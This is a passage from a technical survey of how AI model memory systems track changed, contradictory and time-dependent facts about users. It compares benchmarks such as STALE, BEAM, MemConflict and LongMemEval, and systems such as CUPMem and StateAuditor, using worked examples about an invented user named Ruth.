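| Zep | 10 / 0 / 19 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 0 / 7.5 | 8 / 0 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

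Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but it resisted only 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact. For Qwen3.5-27B, the corresponding figures were 76% and 4%. Evidently, a model can identify a fact as outdated when asked and still rely on it in other responses. Spreading changes were harder for nearly every system, and Gemini scored 16 to 23 points lower on them, depending on the kind of question.

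Loaded requests make up a third of the overall score, and hardly any system passed them. Without them, Gemini would average about 72% and GPT-5.4 about 23%. Their weight is debatable, because Ruth knows where she lives and wouldn't ask for help as a Seattle resident. The benchmark words these requests in the third person, as if from someone who had missed the news. A bicycle still needs maintenance while its owner's leg heals, so a model that writes a maintenance plan may not have overlooked the injury, though one sentence about the leg would have earned a pass.

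Other loaded requests are more realistic. One user kept two nights a week free for friends, then started night shifts that leave only one evening free. People do keep planning around routines that no longer fit, and an assistant that remembered the shifts could help.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers. The researchers marked 240 of them by hand and agreed with it on 95.8%. On open requests the judge was too strict, failing 7 of the 42 answers that the researchers accepted and passing none that they rejected. If it was equally strict on all open requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% on same-attribute changes should be about 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote all the questions, which might have given it an advantage. The hand marking can't rule this out, although the researchers agreed with the judge about as often on Gemini's answers as on GPT-5.4's.

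The memory systems scored low partly because they used GPT-4o mini to answer the questions. That model got only 8.7% when it read the history itself, with some unrelated chats cut to make it fit. Only LightMem and CUPMem scored higher. Mem0 and Zep did not, but the table doesn't show how they would do with a stronger model.

Results for newer models are scarce. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, giving it a short selection of retrieved passages instead of the whole history. It scored 39.5%. Their retriever found both the old and the new evidence in about 58% of cases, so a better retriever would probably raise the score. Loaded requests were again the hardest, with scores of 21.5% for same-attribute changes and 12.5% for spreading ones. *TRACE* (2026) reports about 90% with a Gemini model on two groups of spreading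 scenarios. But it tested a system of several agents, and even its Static baseline scored 78% and 70% on those groups, so its set-up must differ considerably from the original.

### What LightMem did with the new evidence

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, to find where it failed. When new evidence arrived, LightMem recalled the three stored entries that seemed most relevant and judged whether they needed updating. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those outdated entries needed an update, or about 2% of all cases. Even with perfect judgement, it would have missed the 39.5% of cases in which it didn't recall the outdated entry.

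Both versions therefore stayed in the store, and the retriever later chose between them by relevance to the question.

| | Direct question | Loaded request | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence among the 20 entries retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old entry ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| New entry ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answer although the new evidence was there | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

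One scenario is close to Ruth's. A user based in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in Austin. When asked directly, LightMem answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when a request for neighbourhood resources was worded as if the user still lived in Seattle, the old Seattle entry ranked first, the best Austin entry ranked tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle.

Chao and colleagues conclude that finding the new evidence doesn't ensure that the answer will follow it. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the 99% is weak evidence about LightMem in particular, since GPT-4o mini also failed every loaded request when it read the history without a memory system.

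A model could fail on STALE because it can't choose between two values or because it never realizes that they conflict. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested the simpler case, in which a memory states both the old and the current value. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters followed the old value at most 1% of the time, while two smaller ones followed it half the time. The task was much easier than STALE, with short prompts and three possible answers, but the result suggests that much of the trouble on STALE comes from having to infer the conflict. The larger models were still easy to mislead by making an outdated note look recent. In a test where the prompt also contained a reliable current value, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the outdated note every time once it looked recent enough. A memory system that stamps an old fact with the date of its latest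 rewrite could cause the same mistake.

Models that read the whole history also seem to put off comparing the two messages until they read the question. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text, in the two Qwen3.5 models. When processing the question, the models drew on both relevant chats, but when processing the new chat, they drew on the old one hardly more than on an unrelated neighbouring chat. When they answered open requests correctly, they tended to give the new chat relatively more weight while processing the question. This evidence is suggestive at best, since each group had at most 20 examples and attention doesn't establish what caused an answer.

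### CUPMem: settling the matter when the news arrives

CUPMem, the researchers' own system, tries to resolve the conflict while storing the new message. It sorts facts into 33 slots in ten areas of life, such as health, location and transport. Some slots hold one current value, like the user's home city, and others can hold several.

When a chat arrives, a language model extracts the facts about the user's current situation and adds them to the right slots. The system then looks for older facts that the new ones might have made outdated. It searches the areas the chat is directly about and those a model predicts it could affect, and does a limited search of everything else. For the broken leg, the model should predict an effect on transport, which leads the system to check the cycling commute.

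Another model call decides what to do with each old fact. It can keep the fact, replace it, mark it as outdated, or mark the slot as unknown when the old value is no longer safe to rely on and nothing has replaced it. For example, if Ruth mentioned handing back the keys to her Seattle flat without saying where she was going, her address should be marked unknown. CUPMem keeps outdated facts as history, but it doesn't let the reader treat them as current. It checks the assumptions in each question and blocks any outdated ones before the reader answers.

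With the same GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gain was on loaded requests, from zero to 78% and 75%, which makes sense because the system checks assumptions separately. On open requests, the system scored only 32% for same-attribute changes and 43% for spreading ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. An open request contains no assumption to block, so GPT-4o mini has to identify without a cue that a recorded fact affects the plan. Some answers may also have failed because they were vague, since a model that can't use the old facts may give only general advice.

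CUPMem's score should be discounted somewhat because its developers also designed the test. They say they chose its slots without using the benchmark's list of attributes and fixed them before testing. But both lists include home city, weather and commuting, and the design responds directly to failures the researchers had seen on STALE. The benchmark also lacks scenarios in which nothing has changed, so a system built to retire old facts loses no points for retiring too many. CUPMem costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Chao and colleagues call it a targeted prototype and acknowledge that its fixed slots limit what it can handle.

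### How far a change should spread

A move affects much, but not all, of what an assistant knows about someone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, propose a test for which facts to drop. For each pair of possibly related facts, their system, StateGraph, asks a model whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true and all the other evidence stayed the same. The table applies their rules to invented facts about Ruth.

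| Stored fact | If Ruth no longer lives in Seattle | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the office from her Seattle flat | It fails | Mark as outdated |
| Works for a Seattle design firm | Unclear, as she may work remotely | Mark as uncertain |
| Takes a pottery class in Seattle, which she later said had moved online | It would fail, but the later message supports it | Keep |
| Has a nervous cat | Unaffected | Keep |

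When a fact becomes outdated, StateGraph also considers the facts that depend on it. Suppose a user says they are free on Friday afternoon, and the assistant concludes that a 3pm meeting is possible and prepares to book it. If the user then mentions a Friday flight, the system has to withdraw that conclusion and stop the booking, even though nobody has mentioned the meeting again.

Wang and colleagues compared StateGraph with a reconstruction of CUPMem on 50 cases, scoring how accurately each identified the affected facts. StateGraph scored 6.9 points higher when the effect was one step away and 26.0 points higher at three or more steps. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, while CUPMem used about 90,600. The size of the lead is uncertain because the researchers wrote the cases and rebuilt CUPMem themselves. Still, CUPMem doesn't record which facts depend on which others, so it would plausibly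 miss effects several steps away.

Marking the right facts may not change many answers. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, labels facts that depend on a changed one "needs verification" or keeps them available only for questions about the past. When the researchers stopped changes from spreading to dependent facts, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not a statistically significant difference. They had also given the system the links between facts, and finding those links in ordinary conversation is probably the harder part.

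### Checking the answer as well as the store

Sun and He start from the open requests on which CUPMem did badly, and argue that an answer can depend on an outdated fact without mentioning it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may include only places around Seattle without stating the outdated assumption that the user lives there, so a checker that looks for false statements in the draft finds none. When they asked GPT-5.5 to list the outdated assumptions behind a draft, it found the relevant one for every loaded request and 88% of direct questions, but only 38% of open requests.

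Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each current value. A model proposes each change with a quotation from the old record and one from the new, and ordinary code checks that both quotations are real and that the new one is later. The system then rewrites the draft if necessary. With Claude Sonnet 5's drafts, this raised the overall score from 39.5% to 73.6%. The score on open requests rose from 63.5% to 80.5% for same-attribute changes and from 49% to 75.5% for spreading ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with CUPMem's because the models, the judge and the text given to the reader all differ. On a harder set of 120 scenarios that Claude wrote, the method brought no gain.

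Unlike Chao and colleagues, Sun and He also measured false alarms. On 237 invented items in which nothing had changed, an earlier version of StateAuditor wrongly declared facts outdated 5% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of item. The final version did so only 0% to 5% of the time, but it also caught fewer real changes (87.5%, down from 97.5%). Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), two of whom also worked on STALE, have since built MirageBench, a benchmark for a related error in which a model makes up facts about a user.

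StateAuditor can also answer and then ask the user to confirm a fact, which would suit the scorpion case, but it asked far too often. In conversations where nothing had changed, it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question, and the models that judged these questions rated between 56% and 94% of them unnecessary. A version that repairs answers without asking questions rewrote 3% and scored 72.3% on STALE, only 1.3 points lower than the full version. Sun and He recommend that version wherever needless questions would annoy users.

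## Conflicts that the newest statement does not settle

In every STALE scenario, the later message shows what is currently true, and the assistant only has to notice. But a later statement can be a mistake, be true only in some circumstances, or come from a source no more reliable than the earlier one. Suppose a memory store holds two records about Ruth, "drinks coffee" from March and "drinks tea" from June. There are at least four possible explanations for these records.

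| What happened | Example | What the assistant should keep |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Ruth gave up coffee in May | Tea now, coffee for questions about March |
| The earlier record was a mistake | Ruth has always drunk tea, and in March she was buying coffee for her team | Tea, for March as well |
| Both hold under different conditions | Ruth drinks coffee at work and tea at home | Both, each with its condition |
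| The sources disagree and nothing decides | Ruth says she has switched to tea, but her receipts show coffee beans every week | Both, with their sources, marked as unresolved |

The newest-wins rule gives "tea" in all four cases. That is the right drink for today in the first two cases, an update and a correction, but it is wrong at Ruth's office in the third case and a guess in the fourth.

### Updating and revising

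In 1991, the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon explained why changes in the world and corrections of mistakes should be handled differently. They used "updating" for bringing beliefs into line with a world that has changed, and "revising" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same. The same new sentence can lead to different conclusions about the present, as well as the past, depending on whether it is treated as an update or a revision.

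Suppose Ruth says in March that either her sister or her neighbour has a key to her flat, but not both, and she can't remember which. In June the assistant records "neighbour has a key". Ruth may have found out that the neighbour had the key all along, or she may have made sure that the neighbour had one, getting a copy cut if necessary.

Let *K* be the set of situations that the March record allows, and *N* the set of situations in which the June statement is true. The distance *d* between two situations is the number of facts on which they differ, and the distance from a situation to *K* is its distance to the nearest member of *K*. Then

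revise(*K*, *N*) = the members *w* of *N* with the smallest *d*(*w*, *K*),

update(*K*, *N*) = for each *k* in *K*, the members *w* of *N* with the smallest *d*(*w*, *k*), all put together.

| Situation in March | Nearest situation in which the neighbour has a key | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sister has a key | Both have one | 1 |
| Only the neighbour has a key | Only the neighbour has one | 0 |

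Revising keeps only the second row, because it requires no changes and the first requires one. If Ruth has only found out who had the key, her sister has none. Updating keeps both rows, because either could have been the starting point, so her sister may still have a key. If Ruth asks how many keys to collect before she moves out, the answer is one under revising and possibly two under updating.

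A store that simply overwrites the old value can't record whether that value was wrong or had only gone out of date. Qin and Lu's system has separate operations for the two cases, marking a wrong value as contradicted and an outdated one as superseded. A language model still has to choose between the operations, often based on a passing remark.

### BEAM's planted contradictions

Unlike LongMemEval, BEAM has a separate category for contradictions. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, which is built from 100 conversations of roughly 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation follows one invented user through one storyline, such as buying a rental property, instead of combining chats from unrelated people.

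A language model wrote a dated plan for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 then added three points on contradictions, updates and standing instructions to every stage of the plan. Other models turned the plan into a dialogue. The longest conversations link ten plans and average more than 10,000 user messages. GPT-4.1 mini then drafted the questions, and people chose the valid ones and wrote the marking rubrics.

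Each conversation has two questions on each of ten abilities, which makes 2,000 questions across all conversations. The abilities are handling contradictions, handling knowledge updates, recalling facts, combining facts, working out times, putting events in order, summarizing, following instructions, following preferences and abstaining. People rated the conversations about 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, but they read only samples of each one, so they could have missed accidental contradictions in the rest.

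In one contradiction question, the user asks, "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" The user has said that they never have, and has also mentioned attending a webinar about rentals in Turkey. The rubric has four parts:

- The answer says that the information is contradictory.
- It mentions the first claim.
- It mentions the second claim.
- It asks which is correct.

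An LLM judge scores each part 0, 0.5 or 1, and the final score is the average. To get full marks, the assistant must therefore report the conflict and ask about it, even if it can work out the right answer by itself.

It is doubtful that the statements in the webinar example conflict, because the published example doesn't give their order. If the user said "never" first and attended the webinar later, the facts changed and the answer is yes. The statements conflict only if the user said "never" afterwards.

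Tavakoli and colleagues tested each of four models in three ways: with as much of the conversation as fit in the input, with a plain search for the five closest exchanges, and with their own memory system, LIGHT, which adds running notes to a search. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the twelve combinations.

| Conversation length | Contradictions | Knowledge updates |
|---|---|---|
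| 100,000 tokens | 0.6–5.0% | 12.5–45.0% |
| 500,000 tokens | 1.0–5.3% | 10.7–33.8% |
| 1 million tokens | 0.7–5.0% | 6.4–41.4% |
| 10 million tokens | 0–5.0% | 5.0–37.5% |

Length can't be the main cause of the low contradiction scores, since they are already close to zero in the shortest conversations. Better retrieval didn't help much with contradictions. In conversations of one million tokens, LIGHT raised GPT-4.1 nano's score on updates from 15.0% to 39.2%, but the model's score on contradictions fell from 5.0% to 2.1%.

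The contradiction scores are low enough to raise questions about the marking. An answer that confidently gives one side, such as "No, you've never attended one", mentions one of the two claims and should earn a quarter of the marks. If every answer did this, the average would be 25%. Either most answers were too vague to state either claim, or the judge gave credit for a claim only when the answer presented it as one side of a conflict. An update question may need only one figure, such as $60,000, so the gap between the columns is partly because the contradiction rubric requires more. The four models, which include Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-32B, are also well behind current ones.

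Still, the result fits how these systems work. A question about webinars doesn't mention any conflict, and a model that finds both statements may just pick one. A store that keeps only the newest value lacks half of what the rubric requires.

*Fortunate Recall* compares memory systems on 280 BEAM questions. Its own system got 46.8% right and Mem0 got 32.9%, a lead of about 39 questions. The paper attributes 23 to 26 of those questions to general records of whether each fact is still current, and 10 to 13 to sorting facts into 11 categories that change at different rates. The categories helped mainly with contradictions.

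This may be partly because the system has a rule to retire an old statement when a new one clearly replaces it, but to keep both when the evidence is weak. For example, "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", while "thinking about moving to London" does not. Keeping both statements gives the reader a chance to notice a conflict. The categories matter less elsewhere. On the paper's own benchmark of 516 questions, replacing them with three general rules lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the system made up answers about twice as often.

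### When the later statement is false

Unlike BEAM, *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to decide which side of a contradiction is right. It divides conflicts into three types. In a dynamic conflict, a later true statement replaces an earlier one. In a static conflict, a later false statement contradicts a stable fact and should not overwrite it. In a conditional conflict, several statements are valid, each in its own circumstances, and the system has to pick the one that fits the question.

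A system that always trusts the newest statement would do well on dynamic conflicts and fail static ones, while a system that always trusts the first statement would do the reverse. Tests that contain only dynamic conflicts can't detect whether a system always trusts the newest statement. According to Tao and colleagues, LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench are such tests.

When a fact can't change, the newest statement about it may be the false one. If Ruth gives her birthplace as Tacoma in March and Spokane in June, one of the statements must be wrong, so this is a case for revising. But the June statement could be either a slip or a correction of an earlier slip. In MemConflict, the user profile behind the conversation determines which statement is correct. An assistant has no such profile and would need a clue in the conversation, such as Ruth mentioning the Tacoma hospital where she was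 born.

Tao and colleagues fed the sessions to six memory systems one at a time and asked questions after each session that contained a conflict. They also added records that resembled the right one but concerned something else. The systems differed in which of the three types they handled well. Longer histories, more distracting records, indirect questions and a greater distance between the conflicting statements all made results worse. The researchers also checked whether each system had retrieved the record that supported the answer. Answering correctly and retrieving the right record often didn't coincide, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a system resolved the conflict.

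### Traps for simple rules

StateMemBench, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* introduced in August 2026, builds its questions around shortcuts that can give wrong answers. For each scenario, a program generates a sequence of events, such as setting a rule, changing a value or making a temporary exception, and calculates the right answer by replaying them all. Other programs take shortcuts. One uses the most recent mention, another uses the most frequent, and another repeats a stated total without recalculating it. A scenario counts as a trap if at least one shortcut gives a different answer from the full replay. Using the most recent mention therefore fails on some questions but not necessarily all.

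The table gives invented examples of four kinds of trap. A fifth kind combines several.

| Trap | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A value has changed or an exception has lapsed | Ruth's food budget is $300, or $500 in December only. What is it in January? | $300 |
| A competitor gets more attention | Ruth has booked the small hall but keeps talking about the large one. Which did she book? | The small hall |
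| A result needs recalculating | Twelve guests at $40 each cost $480, and Ruth then adds two guests. What is the total? | $560 |
| An old decision still stands | Ruth chose a caterer and later grumbled about the price. Who is catering? | The same caterer |

The benchmark has 234 scenarios and 322 questions. Unlike in STALE, the links between facts are explicit, so a system doesn't have to infer them. The conversations are also short, at most about 15,000 tokens. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 14.9% with the full history in its input, compared with 66.6% on LongMemEval. In 64.0% of cases it gave the answer that the trap was designed to produce. Mem0 with the same model scored 17.7%. The best model given the full history, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 27.7%. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and tested no large frontier model, so the best current systems may do much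 better.

The researchers' own memory system, StateMem, records which facts depend on which and flags the dependent ones when something changes. It scored 36.3% with DeepSeek. The researchers acknowledge that its design mirrors the shortcuts behind the traps, so its lead is an upper limit on its gain elsewhere. On the long conversations, the flagging also lowered the score by 12.5 points for decisions that still stood, because the system too readily treated them as doubtful.

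A simpler remedy raised scores by 32 to 67 points across six memory and search systems on a subset of 60 questions. The model first had to write out each relevant value and its changes in order, then apply four rules: later statements replace earlier ones, standing rules outrank single instances, the model must recalculate totals, and a fact lapses only if it expires or something explicitly replaces it. The history and rules themselves accounted for 15 to 32 of the added points, and the extra text accounted for the rest. Preferring the newest statement is therefore still useful, as long as other rules limit it.

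### Conflicts with no single answer

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark built from 541 conflicts that have no single right answer, unlike those in StateMemBench and MemConflict, which always have one. Each conflict comes with a set of records about an invented person and an ordinary request that leaves out the detail needed to settle the conflict.

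In 193 of the conflicts, the right choice depends on context. For example, the best way to reach a colleague called Greg is in person while he is on deployment and by detailed text during contract work, but the request doesn't specify which applies. In 121, a person keeps reversing a habit, such as adopting a strict sleep schedule, dropping it and taking it up again. In the other 227, sources disagree. In one case, a written policy requires individual insurance claims but a spoken exception allows joint ones, and nobody has verified that whoever granted the exception had the authority.

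Yang and colleagues tried one fixed rule on each type.

| Rule | Conflicts | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest record | Habits that keep reversing | The latest phase may not last |
| Go with the majority | Choices that depend on context | How often a context comes up doesn't show which one applies now |
| Rank the sources in a fixed order | Sources that disagree | A source may be reliable on one matter and not on another |

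All three rules pick one value every time they produce an answer, however weak the evidence. The majority vote was tied in 28.0% of the context conflicts, and in 71.5% the margin was one record or less. A program that looked for openly opposed wording detected only 18.1% of the conflicts.

The comparison is not quite fair to the rules. The conflicts are designed to have no single answer, and the rubric rewards caution and good questions, so a rule that picks a value was bound to score badly. For this reason, Yang and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnosis, not a ranking. The benchmark also has no matching cases where the conflict does have an answer, so it can't show whether a model hedges when it should commit.

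Two LLM judges rated responses by five language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing the right degree of confidence, asking for the missing detail and staying faithful to the records. Even when given all the relevant records, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. Every model scored lowest on asking. On reversing habits, the models averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness but only about 0.7 for asking. They accurately described a person who had repeatedly started and abandoned the same routine, then recommended a routine as if the person would now stick to it.

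A memory system can drop one side of a conflict before the records reach the model, which then has no indication that the answer is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues had memory systems extract the records from conversations, Letta kept the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1% and MemOS in 46.2%.

Qin and Lu's system is meant to prevent this loss. If two messages name different rooms for the same meeting and nothing shows which is right, the system keeps the first room as the current value, marks it as contested and stores the second as an alternative. If a later message settles the matter, the system promotes one room and marks the other as contradicted. Qin and Lu included such unresolved reports in their tests and say that their system settles a conflict once instead of every time somebody asks. Until the conflict is settled, though, the first room remains the current value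 only because it was reported first. A reader that overlooks the "contested" mark would send people there without good reason.

### Asking, hedging or choosing

Yang and colleagues also propose a policy that lets the assistant choose among six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask the user, check an outside source, put off the decision or suggest an easily reversed trial. It should take the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. In their tests, the policy improved Claude Sonnet 5's responses, particularly on reversing habits and conflicting sources. GPT-4o also improved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained in calibration but lost about as much elsewhere.

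A rough calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *q* the cost to the user of answering a question. Guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so asking is better when

1 − *p* > *q*/*L*.

If a mistake would be 20 times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If Ruth has said both that she is allergic to penicillin and that she takes it without trouble, a mistake could be thousands of times as bad as a question, so the assistant should ask even if it is nearly certain. If the assistant is choosing between coffee and tea for a sample shopping list, a mistake may bother her less than a question would, so it should just pick one.

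Hedging works well when the user already knows the missing detail and the reply can stay short, as in "coffee if this is for the office, tea if it's for home". Asking works only if the user knows the answer. In the insurance case, the person can't tell whether the spoken exception is valid, so they should get it confirmed in writing. Someone who repeatedly fails to keep a sleep schedule probably doesn't know whether the next attempt will last, so a two-week trial makes more sense than a question.

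An assistant that keeps asking users to resolve conflicts risks making its memory useless, since memory is meant to save people from repeating themselves. StateAuditor asked many needless questions, and BEAM would do little to discourage them. If a system answered an update question with "You said $50,000 and later $60,000. Which is right?", a sensible user would reject the answer, but it would probably pass the rubric because it contains the right figure.

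The objection is weaker if the assistant waits until a conflict affects an answer and stores the reply. If the same fact will matter *n* more times, and the assistant would otherwise make the same guess each time, asking once is worthwhile when *n*(1 − *p*)*L* > *q*. The question may therefore be worth asking if it affects a year of shopping lists, even if it wouldn't be for a single list. The store has to record Ruth's full reply. If she answers "coffee at work, tea at home" and the system saves only "tea", it will have to ask her again or get her office order wrong.

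## Placing facts in time and giving the same answer later

"Temporal consistency" can mean placing facts correctly in time (when something happened, in what order, for how long, and what was true on a past date) or giving the same answer at different times when nothing relevant has changed. If Ruth tells her assistant in June that she drinks coffee at work and tea at home, it should still be able to say so in July, but its answers about March should allow for different habits. A system can have one kind of consistency without the other. For example, an assistant that tells Ruth every week that she moved in May, when she moved in June, gives the same answer each time but gets the month wrong.

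### "Where did I live in March?"

If the assistant deleted "lives in Seattle" when Ruth mentioned her move, it would search the right city when she asked for a dentist in September. But if she later filled in a form that asked for her March address, the store would hold only Portland.

Keeping the old record helps only if the store also shows when each record applied.

| What the store holds | Where do I live? | Where did I live in March? | Where did I live on 8 June? |
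|---|---|---|---|
| Portland only | Portland | Portland, or no answer | Portland |
| Both cities, no dates | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Both, with the date of the session | Portland | Seattle | Seattle (wrong) |
| Both, with the period when each was true | Portland | Seattle | Portland |

The third row goes wrong because Ruth mentioned the move on 12 June but had moved on about 5 June. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on memory for personal assistants, discusses an early design that stamped every observation with a time. It draws the same distinction between the timestamp of a memory and the validity interval of a fact, which is the period when the fact is true.

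### When it was true and when the assistant learned it

Zep's memory product keeps both kinds of date. Its underlying software, Graphiti, has one timeline for when a fact was true and another for when the system created and retired the record, according to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026). When a new fact contradicts an old one, the software closes the old one instead of overwriting it. Database designers call the two timelines valid time and transaction time, and they call a store with both bitemporal. Here is how such a store might describe Ruth after she corrects the date of her accident in July.

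| Record | When it was true | When the store relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Seattle | Until 5 June | From 3 March |
| Lives in Portland | From 5 June | From 12 June |
| Chipped a tooth on 2 March | Never | 3 March to 10 July |
| Chipped a tooth on 1 March | 1 March | From 10 July |

A move sets the date when a fact stopped being true, while a correction sets the date when the store stopped relying on a record, so updates and corrections stay distinct. The dates when the store relied on each record also explain the assistant's past behaviour. If Ruth complains that the assistant suggested a Seattle dentist on 8 June, the store shows that her move hadn't been recorded by then.

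To answer a question about a past date *t*, the software looks for facts with

start ≤ *t* and (no end, or *t* < end).

*ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes another memory system, uses essentially this rule.

The rule depends on accurate dates, and systems often fill them in crudely. *ElephantBroker* ends the old fact when it stores the new one. For Ruth that would be 12 June, so the lookup for 8 June would again return Seattle. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), a fact typically starts on the date of the conversation. A lookup for February would return no home for Ruth, because she first mentioned Seattle on 3 March. Both systems have two timelines but partly fill the first with dates from the second.

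The alternative is to work out dates from what the user says. *Graph-based Agent Memory* describes TReMu, a system that separates the session's date from the event's date, so that "last Friday" gets a calendar date, and then writes Python code to do the date arithmetic. Inferred dates can be wrong too, as with the support-group record that Hindsight dated to 1 January.

Some systems use labels instead. A-TMA, for example, marks memories as current, historical or transitional, according to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026). Labels would be enough to find Ruth a dentist. But if she had lived in Tacoma before Seattle, both cities would be historical, and the assistant couldn't tell from the labels which one to put on the form.

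### Finding records from the right weeks

LongMemEval has 127 answerable temporal questions and six unanswerable ones. Some are about order, such as whether the user started tomato or marigold seeds first. Others are about durations, such as how long the user had been taking guitar lessons when they bought an amplifier. Still others are about periods, such as which airline the user flew with most in March and April.

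Similarity search is bad at answering questions that depend on a date. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks which restaurant the assistant recommended last weekend. The record from that Saturday probably doesn't contain the words "last weekend", and every other chat about restaurants resembles the question just as closely. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* notes that an entry like dinner with family can recur hundreds of times in a year. Often only the date distinguishes these dinners, so the wrong ones can fill the search results.

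Wu and colleagues' remedy is to search by date as well. While storing each session, a model lists the events whose dates it can work out. A model then infers a date range from each question, and the search drops everything outside it. If the question doesn't refer to a time, the model is supposed to give no range. The table shows the percentage of relevant records retrieved for temporal questions on M, the version with 500 sessions.

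| Records searched | Number returned | No date range | Range from GPT-4o | Range from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5 | 63.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Sessions | 10 | 65.1 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| Sessions with extracted facts | 5 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Sessions with extracted facts | 10 | 72.1 | 79.7 | 71.1 |
| Rounds | 5 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| Rounds | 10 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| Rounds with extracted facts | 5 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
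| Rounds with extracted facts | 10 | 55.0 | 72.2 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues report average relative gains with GPT-4o of 6.8% for sessions and 11.3% for rounds, which come to 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The average for rounds depends heavily on the last row. Without that row it would be under 5%, so the method helps, but usually by less than 11.3%.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the method lowered recall in seven of the eight rows. The model often gave a date range when the question didn't need one. Asked on 10 March which seeds came first, it gave 1 to 10 March, which would exclude a record of tomatoes sown in February. GPT-4o correctly gave no range. Like deleting records, a wrong range can remove the evidence needed for an answer, while a missing range leaves the search unchanged.

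*RL-Guided Temporal Localization* reduces this risk in two ways. First, it trains a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to predict date ranges. The model is rewarded for recognizing whether a question needs a date range, choosing the right dates, retrieving the evidence and leading to a correct answer. Second, it runs an ordinary similarity search alongside the search by date. Records outside the predicted range lose points according to how many days they are from it, but their scores never drop to zero, so a strong match with the wrong date can still be retrieved. The system scored 61.52% on LifeBench, a test with about 13,000 entries per invented user over one year, and 78.96% on LoCoMo. Both scores cover several types of question, but they suggest that Llama failed more because it wasn't trained for the task than because of its size.

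The best systems now get nearly all of LongMemEval's temporal questions right. Out of 133 questions, including six that have no answer, Chanhnourack reports 128 correct for the better run of his product, Archivist, and quotes 127 for Chronos. But the marking is generous, because Wu and colleagues tell the judge not to penalize answers that are off by one day, week or month. Accepting 19 days for 18 is harmless, but if Ruth has lived in Portland for three months, the judge would also accept "two months" or "four months", and either error could matter if she were applying for something that required three months' residence.

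There is also little evidence here about commercial assistants. Wu and colleagues left the questions that depend on session dates out of their hand-typed trial of August 2024 because testing them properly would have meant chatting with the products over several months.

### Putting events in order

BEAM tests order separately. The assistant has to list events from a conversation in the order in which they came up, and Tavakoli and colleagues score the list with Kendall's rank correlation. A language model first matches the events in the answer to those in the key. The score then depends on pairs. If *C* pairs of events are in the right order and *D* pairs are in the wrong order, then, with no ties,

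τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*).

Suppose Ruth chipped her tooth, moved, swapped her driving licence and found a dentist, in that order. Four events make six pairs.

| Order in the answer | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth, move, licence, dentist | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Tooth, licence, move, dentist | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Dentist, move, licence, tooth | 1 | 5 | −0.67 |
| Dentist, licence, move, tooth | 0 | 6 | −1 |

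A random order scores zero on average. Tavakoli and colleagues use a version called τ-b, which adjusts for ties, and say that it also reflects whether events are present. Whether it does depends on how the scoring handles missing events. If it counts only the matched events, an answer that listed only the move and the licence, in that order, would score 1.

Across four models, three methods and all conversation lengths, the scores ranged from about 0.16 to 0.27. If these are plain τ values, as the description suggests, a score of 0.2 means about 60% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The scores barely changed with conversation length, perhaps because they were already close to chance.

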